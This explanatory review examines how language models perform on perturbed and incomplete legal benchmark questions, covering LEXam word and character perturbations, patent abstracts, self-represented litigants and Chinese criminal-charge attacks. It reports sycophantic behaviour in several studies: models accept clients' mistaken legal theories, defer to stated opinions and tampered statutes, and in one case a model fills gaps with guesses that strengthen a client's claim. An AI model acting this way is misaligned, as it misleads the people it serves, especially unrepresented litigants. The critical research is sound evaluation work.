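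The study covers seven datasets, five of them legal, but the team perturbed only three. One is LEXam, a set of law exam questions. The other two test general language skills. In XNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, they answer questions about a short passage. The team tested the models on EU legislation, court judgments and terms of service only in clean form, so all the study's findings about noisy legal text come from exam questions.

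The clean results on terms of service show why the prompt has to stay fixed. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, rated 300 clauses in each of four languages as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. With a basic prompt, it tended to rate clauses as fairer than they were. When the team told it to judge only the legal effect and not to hesitate to give a strong label, its accuracy in English rose from 44% to 66%. Only one perturbation in the study changed accuracy on LEXam by more than that.

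### The exams and the two perturbations

*LEXam* (2025) contains 4,886 questions in English and German from 340 exams in 116 law school courses. The exams cover Swiss, EU and international law. The team used 500 multiple-choice questions with four options and 400 open questions in each language. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each answer to the open questions from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's reference answer. These scores are not comparable with those from LEXam's own expert-verified grader, which uses GPT-4o.

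Both perturbations came from nlpaug, a free Python library for altering text. The first inserts random characters into words. By default these can be letters, digits or symbols, so "termination" might become "te7rminHat%io2n". This is a poor imitation of typing errors and OCR noise, though the paper presents it as imitating both. OCR software mostly confuses characters that look alike or drops them, and people hit neighbouring keys. Inserting characters keeps all the original letters in order, which makes the word easier to recover. The library has a separate OCR tool, which the team did not use.

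The second perturbation replaces whole words using BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the words around them. The library hides a word and fills the gap with one of BERT's suggestions, by default from its 100 most likely. Ioannou and colleagues describe the replacements as semantically similar, but the method only looks for words that fit the sentence, even if they change its meaning. For example, "shall", "may" and "will" all fit in "the tenant ___ pay the rent".

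The word-replacement test on LEXam covered Gemini 1.5 Flash and a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the character test covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model and task | Unaltered | Characters inserted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English multiple choice | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, German multiple choice | 51% | 47% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English open questions | 4.14 | 4.02 | 3.28 |
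| Gemini 2.5 Flash, German open questions | 3.62 | 3.19 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, English multiple choice | 48% | not run | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, German multiple choice | 40% | not run | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, English open questions | 3.71 | not run | 2.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, German open questions | 2.77 | not run | 2.21 |

Inserting characters did not affect accuracy on English multiple-choice questions and lowered the score on English open questions by only 0.12. In German, it lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 4 points and the open-question score by 0.43. Replacing words lowered results more in all four comparisons, and Ioannou and colleagues conclude that changing words harms model performance more than changing characters does.

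They also credit Gemini 2.5 Flash with better robustness than its predecessor. Its scores were higher after word replacement, but they were also higher before it. In English multiple choice, its performance drop ratio was 32%, compared with 21% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of that difference comes from guessing, which earns 25% on a four-option test and so limits how far a weaker model's score can fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 49% of its lead over guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 43%. In German, the newer model lost the smaller share, 31% compared with 40%. The newer model was clearly more accurate, but these results provide little evidence that altered words affected it less.

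Gemini 2.5 Flash also often did not follow the required answer format, which its predecessor had followed, so the team had to extract some of its answers by hand. A firm that reads answers automatically would have missed some of them.

### How many words changed

The paper reports doses of 15% of words for replacement on LEXam and 30% for character insertion. The real doses may have been much smaller, because nlpaug by default alters at most ten words in a text, and its source code applies this cap after calculating the percentage. The paper does not mention the cap. If the team left it at its default, the number of replaced words depended on text length as follows.

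| Length of text | Replaced at a 15% setting | Replaced at a 30% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 words | 2 (29%) | 3 (43%) |
| 50 words | 8 (16%) | 10 (20%) |
| 100 words | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 400 words | 10 (2.5%) | 10 (2.5%) |

The library rounds up, so short texts are changed at a higher rate than stated. Long texts are changed at a far lower rate than stated, and above 66 words the two settings produce the same number of changes. A law exam question that sets out the facts of a dispute can easily exceed that length.

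The gap between the paper's description and the library's code is wider for inserted characters. The insertion rate is described in the paper as 30% at every character position, but the code first picks the words to alter and applies that rate only within them. In a question of 400 words and about 2,400 characters, the paper's description would mean some 720 insertions, and few people could read the result. With the default cap, the code would damage ten words and add perhaps 30 characters.

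The library's default settings also skip any word shorter than four characters, so it never changes "not", "may", "or" or "any", or the number in a notice period of "six" months or "30" days. These are among the words and numbers a lawyer would most want tested.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's steady English score is therefore weak evidence that it can read badly corrupted text. Zhuo and colleagues' experiment with invisible control characters shows how much the amount of noise matters. But word replacement was also capped, so if ten changed words in a long question were enough to cut accuracy from 74% to 50%, each change had a large effect.

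The cap also makes the comparison between the two perturbations fairer than it first appears, because both would alter ten words in a long question. A reader can usually recover "termination" from "te7rminHat%io2n", where random characters have been added to the word. If "construction" replaces "termination", the reader can recover the original only if the rest of the question makes it clear, so word replacement would do more harm to a human candidate too.

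### When the new word changes the law

Suppose an exam question states that, under a company's articles, the board shall call a general meeting within 30 days if shareholders with 5% of the votes ask for one. A group with 6% asks, and two months later the board has done nothing. The correct answer is that the board has breached the articles.

If BERT replaces "shall" with "may", the board has a choice and the correct answer changes from yes to no, but the test treats the edit as label-preserving and keeps yes in the answer key. A model that reads the altered question correctly and answers no is marked wrong. A model that misses the change, or defaults to treating articles of this kind as imposing a duty, answers yes and counts as robust.

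The open questions have the same problem, because the judge compares each answer with a reference written for the original question.

A programmer's post about the nlpaug library, *how to replace unk tokens with original tokens in bert nlpaug*, shows how easily word substitution can change meaning. The original sentence told players of a game to deposit "the minimum amount (which is Rs 25/-)". In the library's version, they had to deposit "the entire amount", which was now 10 rupees. Another replacement, "entry cost" for "entry fee", was harmless. The programmer had limited the library to BERT's ten most likely candidates, instead of the default 100. The new sentence reads naturally, so a reader without the original could not tell that the obligation and the sum had changed.

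Ioannou and colleagues do not report how many altered questions kept their original answer, but a rough calculation shows that the questions that lost it could explain the whole 24-point fall in accuracy. The model scored 74% on clean text. If it matches the old answer key only 25% of the time on questions that have lost their original meaning, as a guess would, its expected accuracy on those questions falls by 49 points. About half of the questions would then need to have lost their meaning to produce the whole fall. With ten replaced words per question, this would happen if each replacement had a one-in-fifteen chance of spoiling the question. That rate is plausible for legal text, though nobody has measured it. The fall could also come mostly from the model wrongly answering questions that kept their original answer, and the published totals are not detailed enough to distinguish the two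 explanations.

The general-language results show some signs of the same problem. On XNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). After word replacement, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose "neutral" for most pairs in nearly every language. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing a safe answer when uncertain, but "neutral" may often have been correct. For example, "A woman is buying apples at the market" implies that the woman is buying fruit. If word replacement changes "fruit" to "flowers", the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second.

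XQuAD is the easiest task in the study, because the answer is in the passage. The team set its replacement rate at 30%, twice the LEXam rate. Gemini 1.5 Flash's mean score in English fell from 4.94 to 3.88 out of 5, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, rose from 0.28 to 1.67. If 72% of answers still scored 5 and the other 28% scored 1, the mean would be 3.88 and the standard deviation 1.80, close to the reported 1.67. Most answers therefore seem to have remained perfect while a minority failed completely. Replacing the word that holds the answer would have this effect. If a passage dates a treaty to 1998 and BERT changes the year to 1994, a model that reads the passage accurately will answer 1994 and score badly.

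The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Automatic word replacement lowers scores more than inserting a few characters does, but an unknown part of the loss is due to the test itself.

### Is the German drop real?

The 4-point drop in accuracy on the German multiple-choice questions after character insertion could be due to chance. With 500 questions and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way for a single score, and about 6 points for the difference between two independent samples of that size.

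The model answered the same questions twice, so the samples are not independent, and an item-by-item comparison could show whether the fall in accuracy is likely to be due to chance. A fall of 4 points is a net loss of 20 correct answers. That could mean that 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, or that 70 went one way and 50 the other. A split at least as uneven as the first would occur by chance about once in 450 tests, and one at least as uneven as the second about once in 12. The paper reports only the totals, but the team's software keeps the original and altered version of every input, so the comparison should be easy to make.

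Repeated runs on LEXam would also help. The team ran XNLI 25 times on Gemini 1.5 Flash but reports no repeat runs for LEXam, so variation between runs may also have contributed to the 4 points.

The fall in scores on the German open questions is the only one of the four character results that is clearly larger than sampling error. Scores on single answers had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points, so the difference between two means of 400 answers has a margin of error of about 0.17. The German fall of 0.43 is well outside that margin, while the English fall of 0.12 is within it.

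Most of the drops with word replacement exceed the 6-point margin, including those of 24, 10 and 8 points in multiple choice. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 6-point drop in German is borderline.

### English and other languages

German's compound words may partly explain why inserted characters do more damage in that language. The library adds characters in proportion to a word's length, so "notice" gains two and "Kündigungsfrist", the German for "notice period", gains five. Damage to one German word can also hide information that English spreads over two or three words. Nobody has tested this explanation, and there are others. LEXam consists of real exams, so its English and German questions probably differ in subject as well as language. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also 23 points less accurate on the clean German questions than on the clean English ones, so it may have had less knowledge to rely on when a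 word was unclear.

The pattern reverses for multiple-choice questions with replaced words, where Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 24 points in English but only 8 in German. The team used a different BERT model to replace words in each language, and one may have produced stranger replacements than the other.

XNLI is better for comparing languages because it has the same sentence pairs in each of them. On clean text, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy ranged from 56% in Thai to 73% in English and Spanish. After word replacement, only 4 points separated the best language from the worst. English was still more consistent, meaning that repeated runs gave the same answer more often. In Thai, an average of only 67% of runs gave the most common answer to a question. Languages with a grammar closer to English were generally more consistent, though the comparison includes just six languages.

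On XQuAD, the English score fell by 1.06 points and the Thai score by 0.61, so Thai overtook English for first place with a score of 4.13.

A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model did poorly even on clean text. LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, surprised the team by seeming fairly robust on the XNLI test in Thai, but its clean accuracy there was 34%, about what guessing would achieve with three possible answers. It answered "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, to almost everything, so nearly any change to the text would leave its answers the same. A firm that works in several languages needs to see both the clean accuracy and the drop for each language.

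### A patent test that found almost no effect

Shomee, Maity and Medya (2025) used the same library in *PATENTWRITER* and reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They gave GPT-4o the first claim (the sentence that sets out what the patent protects) from US patents granted in 2022 and asked it to write the abstract, a short summary of the invention. They then altered the claims from medical patents with simulated keyboard errors, BERT word replacements or swaps of neighbouring words, and compared the new abstracts with the published ones.

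The scores came from four measures of similarity. BERTScore and cosine similarity compare numerical representations of the two texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and BLEU counts the short phrases they share. All four run from 0 to 1 in practice.

| Claim given to GPT-4o | BERTScore | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
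| Unaltered | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Keyboard errors | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BERT replacements | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Shomee and colleagues conclude that the perturbations do not affect the writing of abstracts. The scores fell only slightly, but these measures also barely distinguish good models from weak ones. On clean medical claims, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, had a BERTScore of 0.85 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.26. BERT replacements therefore lowered GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score to that of a far smaller model.

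Even a perfectly stable ROUGE-L score would be weak evidence of legal accuracy, because the measure gives a missing "the" the same weight as a missing "not". GPT-4o's abstracts averaged 134 words and the human ones 93. At those lengths, a score of 0.30 means that about 34 words match in order, and losing one of them lowers the score by less than 0.01.

Word overlap can hide changes in meaning, as one of the study's examples shows. The claim covers a dissolvable product made of fibres that contain a "cationic surfactant", which BERT changed to "cationic wetting agent". Wetting agents are only one kind of surfactant, so an abstract that repeated the new term would describe a narrower invention, though nearly all its words would still match. The same claim requires between 3% and 75% surfactant by weight. If "75" became "25", the overlap would fall by a single word. Patent lawyers also distinguish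 "comprising", which allows further components, from "consisting of", which normally excludes them.

Shomee and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics are insufficient for patents, but their concern is that the metrics are insensitive to style. A better test would have a patent lawyer list the features that limit the claim and check whether each one is still correct in the abstract.

Success also means something different in the patent test. If GPT-4o receives a claim containing "wetting agent", a faithful abstract should contain "wetting agent" too. A high score against the original abstract could mean that the model ignored an error in its input, or that it copied the error and the measure didn't detect it. In legal drafting, ignoring the altered word might be a useful correction or a serious mistake, depending on whether the client intended that word.

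### Newer models and a better version of the test

No one seems to have published a repeat of the LEXam experiment on later models, although Google has replaced both of the Gemini models used in it. LEXam also has a set of multiple-choice questions labelled as perturbed, which Ioannou and colleagues did not use. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes the English questions from that set, but uses them to benchmark confidence estimators. The nearest newer evidence is from the general benchmarks of Romanou and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored only modestly lower after word-level edits that nearly always left the right answer unchanged.

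Anyone who repeats the test on legal text should set the limits on altered words explicitly and report how many words changed in each document, because defaults vary even between tools that share code. LangCheck, a testing library that uses nlpaug for some of its perturbations, removes the caps on altered characters and words. Two teams could both report a 30% error rate when one had changed ten words and the other 120.

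The replacement tool also accepts a list of words to leave unchanged and a pattern that can protect every number. A tester could list "shall", "may", "must", "not", "unless" and "except". This would prevent the most obvious changes in meaning, but no list can cover words that matter only in a particular case. For example, changing "written" to "formal" is harmless in a description of a letter but may change the outcome if the contract requires written notice. Synonyms chosen by legal experts are therefore safer, and real errors people make when typing their own legal questions are more realistic than random symbols.

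A lawyer should still read the altered questions before they are used to test the model. Reading 500 questions might take several days, but a random sample of 100 would be enough for a rough estimate of how often the right answer changed. If the lawyer found 20 such questions in the sample, the true rate would probably be between about 13% and 29%, and a large part of any fall in accuracy might come from the outdated answer key rather than the model. Once the lawyer has corrected the key, the questions whose right answer changed are worth keeping as a separate label-changing test.

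## Legal questions written by people without lawyers

Professors write law exam questions so that every fact a student needs is on the page and few others are. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction has nobody to prepare the facts in this way. In June 2026, Lou and Shin of Yale University argued that scores on legal benchmarks therefore overstate how well models would serve people without lawyers. Their argument runs as follows:

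1. Legal benchmarks use facts and questions that experts have already put in order.
2. People who represent themselves write differently. They bury important facts in long stories, leave others out, rely on mistaken ideas about the law and make spelling errors.
3. Models do worse on writing like this, according to general research on long prompts, missing information and typing errors.
4. A benchmark score is therefore an upper bound on the quality of help these people would get, while access to justice depends on the lower bound.

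Most legal benchmarks give the model a finished question and never vary the person asking it. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists LegalBench and LEXam as examples. A few newer benchmarks simulate a client instead.

A model's exam score is not necessarily an upper bound on its accuracy on everyday questions. Whether a landlord may keep a deposit can be a much easier question than a problem in Swiss company law. A model should on average do no better on a garbled question than on a tidy version of the same question, but one that scores 60% on the exam may still be right more than 60% of the time about deposits, even when the tenant writes badly.

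### How self-represented people write

Many people in US courts have no lawyer. McCormack (2024) cites a National Center for State Courts estimate that both sides have lawyers in only 24% of state civil cases. In the federal trial courts, self-represented people filed more than a quarter of non-prisoner civil cases, according to *Mapping the Federal Civil Justice Gap* (2022). *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines a more recent surge in these self-represented filings alongside the spread of generative AI.

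Much of the evidence about how people without lawyers write comes from court filings. Stienstra, Bataillon and Cantone (2011), in *Assistance to Pro Se Litigants in U.S. District Courts*, surveyed 61 chief judges and 90 clerks' offices for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Of the judges who answered, 70% said that unnecessary, illegible or unintelligible filings occurred in most or all self-represented cases, and 49% said the same of incomplete filings. Nineteen clerks' offices named submissions that were hard to read, incomplete or without a discernible issue as one of their top three unresolved problems.

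These impressions date from 2011, before people could use chatbots to clean up their filings, and they cover prisoners as well as other litigants. The survey also combined "unnecessary", "illegible" and "unintelligible" in a single item, so it doesn't show how common spelling mistakes were. Only one judge reported limited English in most or all cases.

In a New Zealand experiment, *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), lay people and lawyers explained the same dispute in a mock online court, and retired judges rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them. The lay claims were worse overall. Lay writers reported fewer of the legally important details, sometimes included one without a clear purpose, and were confused about when a company is responsible. But some lay people wrote very good claims, and some lawyers wrote claims so complex that they would have cost too much to litigate.

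A small study in China also found that lay people leave out more key details. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates had two minutes to read the facts of a real civil case, then described it from memory, as the plaintiff, to a legal assistant. Both groups wrote about the same amount, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. Real plaintiffs know their own cases far better than these students did, so they may forget less, but they may still not know which facts matter.

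In these studies, lay people therefore differ from lawyers most clearly in what they include in their questions. Lou and Shin's own experiment tested typing errors and irrelevant text, but not missing facts or mistaken beliefs.

### Typing errors and descriptions of scenery

Lou and Shin chose 100 English multiple-choice questions at random from LEXam and gave them to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, three small OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. They kept LEXam's prompt unchanged. They scored declining to answer the same as a wrong answer.

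The typing test introduced an error once every two, three or four words by deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A 200-word account of a dispute would therefore contain 100, 67 or 50 errors. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than in most real writing, partly because phones and browsers now flag or correct many misspellings.

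The actual error rates may have been even higher. The paper's example, which starts "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements", is meant to have one error every four words but has one about every two. It also turns "on demand of Katrina" into "no demand fo Katrina". A careful reader can recover the meaning there, but the paper doesn't describe any check that every altered question kept its original answer.

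Lou and Shin tested irrelevant text by adding sentences about beautiful scenery, with no numbers or legal terms. In one version, they put 10 or 30 of these sentences before the question and the same number after it. In the other, they put two between each sentence of the question and between the answer options. They chose scenery because it is easy to tell apart from legal facts, and they expect real stories to cause larger losses. That expectation is reasonable for the first version, but the second doesn't resemble how people write, since a litigant wouldn't put unrelated sentences between answer options.

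Accuracy generally fell in all these tests, but denser errors didn't always lower it further, and the ranking of the three models changed each time. Missing line breaks may explain part of the drop on questions padded with scenery. Lou and Shin removed every line break from these questions so that the layout wouldn't reveal where the question began. In the contract test by Braun and colleagues, that change alone lowered the larger GPT-4.1's score by almost 20 points. A fair comparison would also remove the line breaks from the clean questions.

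The sample is also too small to measure anything but a large effect. With accuracy near 50%, 100 questions give a standard error of 5 points and a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. Comparing the results question by question would help only a little. If 14 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 8 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in nine tests. Changes in the ranking of three similar models are even weaker evidence.

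Lou and Shin call their experiment a primer, meant to show other researchers how such a test might work, and say they draw no substantive conclusions from it. They also ask for larger samples, repeated runs and models from other companies.

### When the important facts are missing

LexPilot, published in October 2026, tests how missing facts affect much newer models. A language model turned each of 432 Chinese civil judgments into two conversations between a client and a lawyer, and two legal experts corrected them. In one, the client gives all the facts that decided the dispute, and in the other those facts are missing. The tested model must predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim.

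The score, quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes mistaking a dismissed claim for a supported one four times as heavily as missing by one category. Each model predicted the outcome from the incomplete conversation, again after asking a simulated client up to three rounds of questions, and finally from the complete conversation.

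| Model | Incomplete | After asking questions | Complete | Complete minus incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 0.235 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 | 0.171 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 | 0.137 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.154 |
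| LegalOne-8B | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 | 0.155 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.321 | 0.369 | 0.484 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 | 0.121 |
| LawLLM-7B | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.218 | 0.057 |

In these cases, the best model, Claude Opus 5, did worse with an incomplete account of the facts than LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, did with a complete one.

This loss differs from one caused by typing errors, which usually don't change the right answer. The experts made sure that no firm conclusion could be reached without the missing facts, so even a perfect lawyer would have had to guess the verdict. A model should ask for those facts, but models seldom do so unless told to.

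Asking questions recovered about a quarter of the average loss, and about 40% for Claude Opus 5. In a separate test, Zhang, Li and colleagues prepared some conversations in which the model's questions brought out the missing facts and others in which they did not. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 with the useful questions and 0.386 with the others, below the 0.431 it scored without asking anything. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern. These results from current models give some support to Lou and Shin's prediction that irrelevant material close to the subject does harm.

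LexPilot's incomplete accounts probably omit more than most real ones do, since the lay students in the same study included about two-thirds of the key details. But its simulated client answers every question cooperatively, so real people might supply less when asked.

### When the client is wrong about the law

Some questions rest on a false premise. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example: "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision?" Ginsburg was in the majority. A good answer has to correct the premise, and refusing to discuss the case would leave the person just as mistaken.

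A client's mistake is often harder to spot. One of DLawBench's 461 cases, all drawn from Chinese or US court decisions, concerns a woman whose restraining order came with a notice that police "shall" arrest anyone who violated the order. She believes the notice gave her a right to have the order enforced. The US Supreme Court held that the police still had discretion despite the word "shall".

In DLawBench, a model plays the lawyer, interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and writes a legal memo. The client answers according to what the party believes. A panel of language models judges the work and sees both those beliefs and the court's findings. The benchmark was published in June 2026 and covers 26 models. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

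Models often collected the facts and then accepted the client's legal theory. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 recorded 95% of the facts, and the judges found support in the interview for everything in its memo. It still scored zero on the legal issues, because it accepted that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

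Zhang, Shi and colleagues also replayed every case with cooperative, deferential, withdrawn and argumentative clients. Deferential and withdrawn clients lowered the models' performance much more than argumentative ones did. A frightened or ashamed person who says little is therefore likely to get poorer help than the cooperative user most tests assume. In one case with a withdrawn client, Kimi-K2.6 filled gaps in the client's story with guesses that strengthened the claim.

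Readers can misunderstand even a correct answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which tested general questions in five languages and included a study with 300 people, found that when models correct a mistaken premise, they tend to surround the correction with agreement and hedging. A lawyer might notice the correction anyway, but someone who is sure of the premise could easily miss it.

### Do better models widen the gap?

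Lou and Shin go further than the upper-bound argument. They say that better legal reasoning does not necessarily make a model more useful to self-represented people, and that the performance gap between tidy and untidy questions may widen if developers keep optimizing for the usual benchmarks.

LexPilot's results contradict the first of these claims and partly support the second. Models that did better on complete accounts generally also did better on incomplete ones. Excluding LawLLM-7B, whose very low scores would dominate the calculation, a model that scored 0.10 higher on complete accounts scored on average about 0.05 higher on incomplete ones. A better model therefore helps both kinds of user, but it helps those who give a complete account about twice as much.

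Some of that widening is unavoidable as models improve, because even a perfect model, which would score 1 on complete accounts, would have to guess on incomplete ones. The proportional loss shows no clear trend, with every model keeping between 60% and 74% of its complete-account score. Letting models question the client also narrows the difference. A lead of 0.10 over another model on complete accounts then came with a lead of about 0.08 on incomplete ones.

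The evidence on mistaken beliefs points against a widening gap. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 questions with false premises about Islamic law. Models with higher overall scores accepted far fewer of these premises (correlation −0.87), although some of this may be built in because the 51 questions were part of the benchmark. DLawBench shows a similar pattern. The number of facts GPT-5.5 handled correctly was about 70% of the number it recorded, compared with 56% for DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, and 42% for the much weaker Olmo-3-32B-Think.

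These comparisons all test different models on simulated clients. None uses questions that people without lawyers wrote about their own disputes or follows a case to its outcome. The gap between represented and unrepresented people also depends on how lawyers use the same models. A lawyer can supply missing facts and catch a wrong answer, so better models could help both sides and still leave the unrepresented person further behind. Measuring this would require comparing the outcomes of real cases in which one or both sides used a model.

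## Misleading additions and material changes in Chinese criminal cases

A case can be impossible to judge if the client leaves out a decisive fact. Case files can also contain misleading additions, such as a statute that doesn't apply or someone's opinion of what the verdict should be. Much of the research on these additions uses Chinese criminal cases, for which large public collections record the charge and the statutes each court applied.

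Suppose a man called Li asks a shop assistant if he can look at a phone worth 12,000 yuan. While the assistant serves someone else, Li leaves with it unseen. Under China's Criminal Law this is theft (Article 264), because the assistant let Li hold the phone but never gave up possession of it. If Li had shown a forged payment confirmation and the assistant had given him the phone to keep, it would be fraud (Article 266).

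Attaching the text of Article 266 to the original case should not change the charge, but adding the forged payment should. A model that ignored every addition, or changed the charge after every addition, would get one of these two versions wrong.

### The rule, the facts and the conclusion

In *J&H* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the University of Waterloo attacked each part of a legal syllogism, an argument that applies a rule to facts to reach a conclusion. In the phone case, the rule is that secretly taking another person's property is theft, the fact is that Li secretly took a phone, and the conclusion is that Li committed theft.

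The team attacked the rule by adding a statute that did not apply, the facts by adding elements of a similar crime, and the conclusion by adding an opinion about the charge from a pupil, a lawyer or a judge. They also tried typing errors and legal synonyms. The paper's list of attack sentences swaps the labels for the lawyer and the judge, so anyone comparing those two should check which sentence each result belongs to.

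Five models, including GPT-3.5 and some built for law, read the facts of each case and chose one of four charges. The two datasets had 15,806 and 3,323 cases, so the 95% margin of error on a model's accuracy is under 1 percentage point for the larger dataset and under 2 for the smaller.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models were not robust to these attacks and may rely on particular words instead of legal logic. Alternatively, a model may treat Article 266 as a hint from the user, because people usually attach a statute to a case when they think it matters. The error therefore doesn't prove that the model cannot apply the law on theft, but it is still a serious fault in a system that retrieves statutes automatically, because the search will sometimes return the wrong one.

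The team also compared retrieving relevant material, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and giving worked examples as remedies. They tested these only against added elements of a similar crime, and without GPT-3.5, so the comparison does not show whether a better prompt protects against an inapplicable statute or a judge's opinion.

### When an addition changes the case

The elements of a crime are the conditions the prosecution has to prove. Whether adding them to a case changes it depends on the wording. "Fraud requires a victim who hands over property because of a deception" is a statement of law that leaves Li's conduct unchanged. "Li deceived the assistant" is a new fact, and a careful lawyer would ask what the lie was and what the assistant did because of it. "Li deceived the assistant into giving him the phone to keep" makes fraud the better answer.

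A test whose answer key still lists theft would then mark the right answer wrong. Automatic word substitution in law exams has the same weakness.

*J&H* also assumes that a defendant's past crimes never affect the charge. That is usually true, but under Article 264, repeated theft can be a crime even when the sums are small. Li's earlier thefts could therefore determine whether taking a cheap phone case was criminal theft.

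Whether a change is material also depends on which answer the test asks for. If Li turns himself in, the charge is still theft, but Article 67, on surrender and confession, now applies and the sentence may be shorter. This edit changes the correct answer in a test that asks for the full list of statutes, but not in one that asks only for the charge.

Missing information can cause similar confusion. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in Chinese criminal judgments, instructed its models to treat sentencing factors the case did not mention, such as surrender or remorse, as absent. Without this rule, one model might treat the defendant as having surrendered and another might not, even though neither had misread the text.

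### The pull of opinions and altered statutes

None of the opinions in *J&H* should affect the charge, since a judge's view does not change what Li did. Evidence from other fields conflicts on whether the speaker's status matters to a model. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. Grammatical person mattered more, with "I believe" pulling models towards a wrong answer more strongly than "they believe". A lawyer who puts a personal view into the question may therefore mislead a model more than a similar remark in the file would.

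*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (November 2026), a study of audit decisions, also describes the evidence on authority as conflicting. It cites a test in which a model screening sales leads followed a sales representative with a stake in the result over written records in nearly every case where the two conflicted.

A false statute can have an even larger effect than a false opinion. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 four-choice questions about how EU legal acts affect one another, such as whether one repeals another. Each model answered without documents, with the correct documents, and with versions in which the team had changed things like dates, scope or the relationship between provisions. The instructions allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading.

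| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With altered documents, the stronger models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the documents led them to particular wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly with no documents and only 14.0% with altered ones, so its answers must have changed from right to wrong on at least 56% of the questions.

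Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more readily to false authority. But the larger models also gained more from the correct documents, so part of the difference may be that they read more accurately. A lawyer who half remembers a date will normally trust what appears to be the official text if it gives a different one. The alterations contained no obvious sign of tampering, so a reliable defence would be to compare the document with the official version before the model reads it.

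### Measuring changes that should matter

A model could pass every test described so far by giving the same answer however the text was changed. In *Which Changes Matter?* (May 2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Griffith University therefore test both edits that preserve the correct label and edits that change it.

In its notation, x is the original case, τ(x) is the altered case and f is the model. The expression 1{...} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and E means the average over all pairs. For label-preserving edits, the measure is invariance:

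Inv(f) = E[1{f(x) = f(τ(x))}]

For label-changing edits, it is change alignment:

Align(f) = E[1{f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)}]

Chen and colleagues correctly say that after a material change the model should give the new right answer, which they call y_τ. But y_τ does not appear in the alignment formula, which checks only whether the answer changed. If someone adds the forged payment to Li's case, the right answer moves from theft to fraud, and the formula gives these scores:

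| Answer before | Answer after | Right after the change? | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Fraud | Yes | 1 |
| Theft | Robbery | No | 1 |
| Fraud | Fraud | Yes | 0 |
| Theft | Theft | No | 0 |

A model that guessed at random among four charges would change its answer in 75% of pairs and score 0.75, but only 25% of its new answers would be right. A better measure would count a pair as correct only when the model answers theft before the change and fraud after it.

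The published results probably don't come from this formula. The appendix defines change alignment as the average score on label-changing edits, which the team calculated by comparing each prediction with the updated list of statutes. On that measure, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and LexGuard, the team's own system, scored 0.84.

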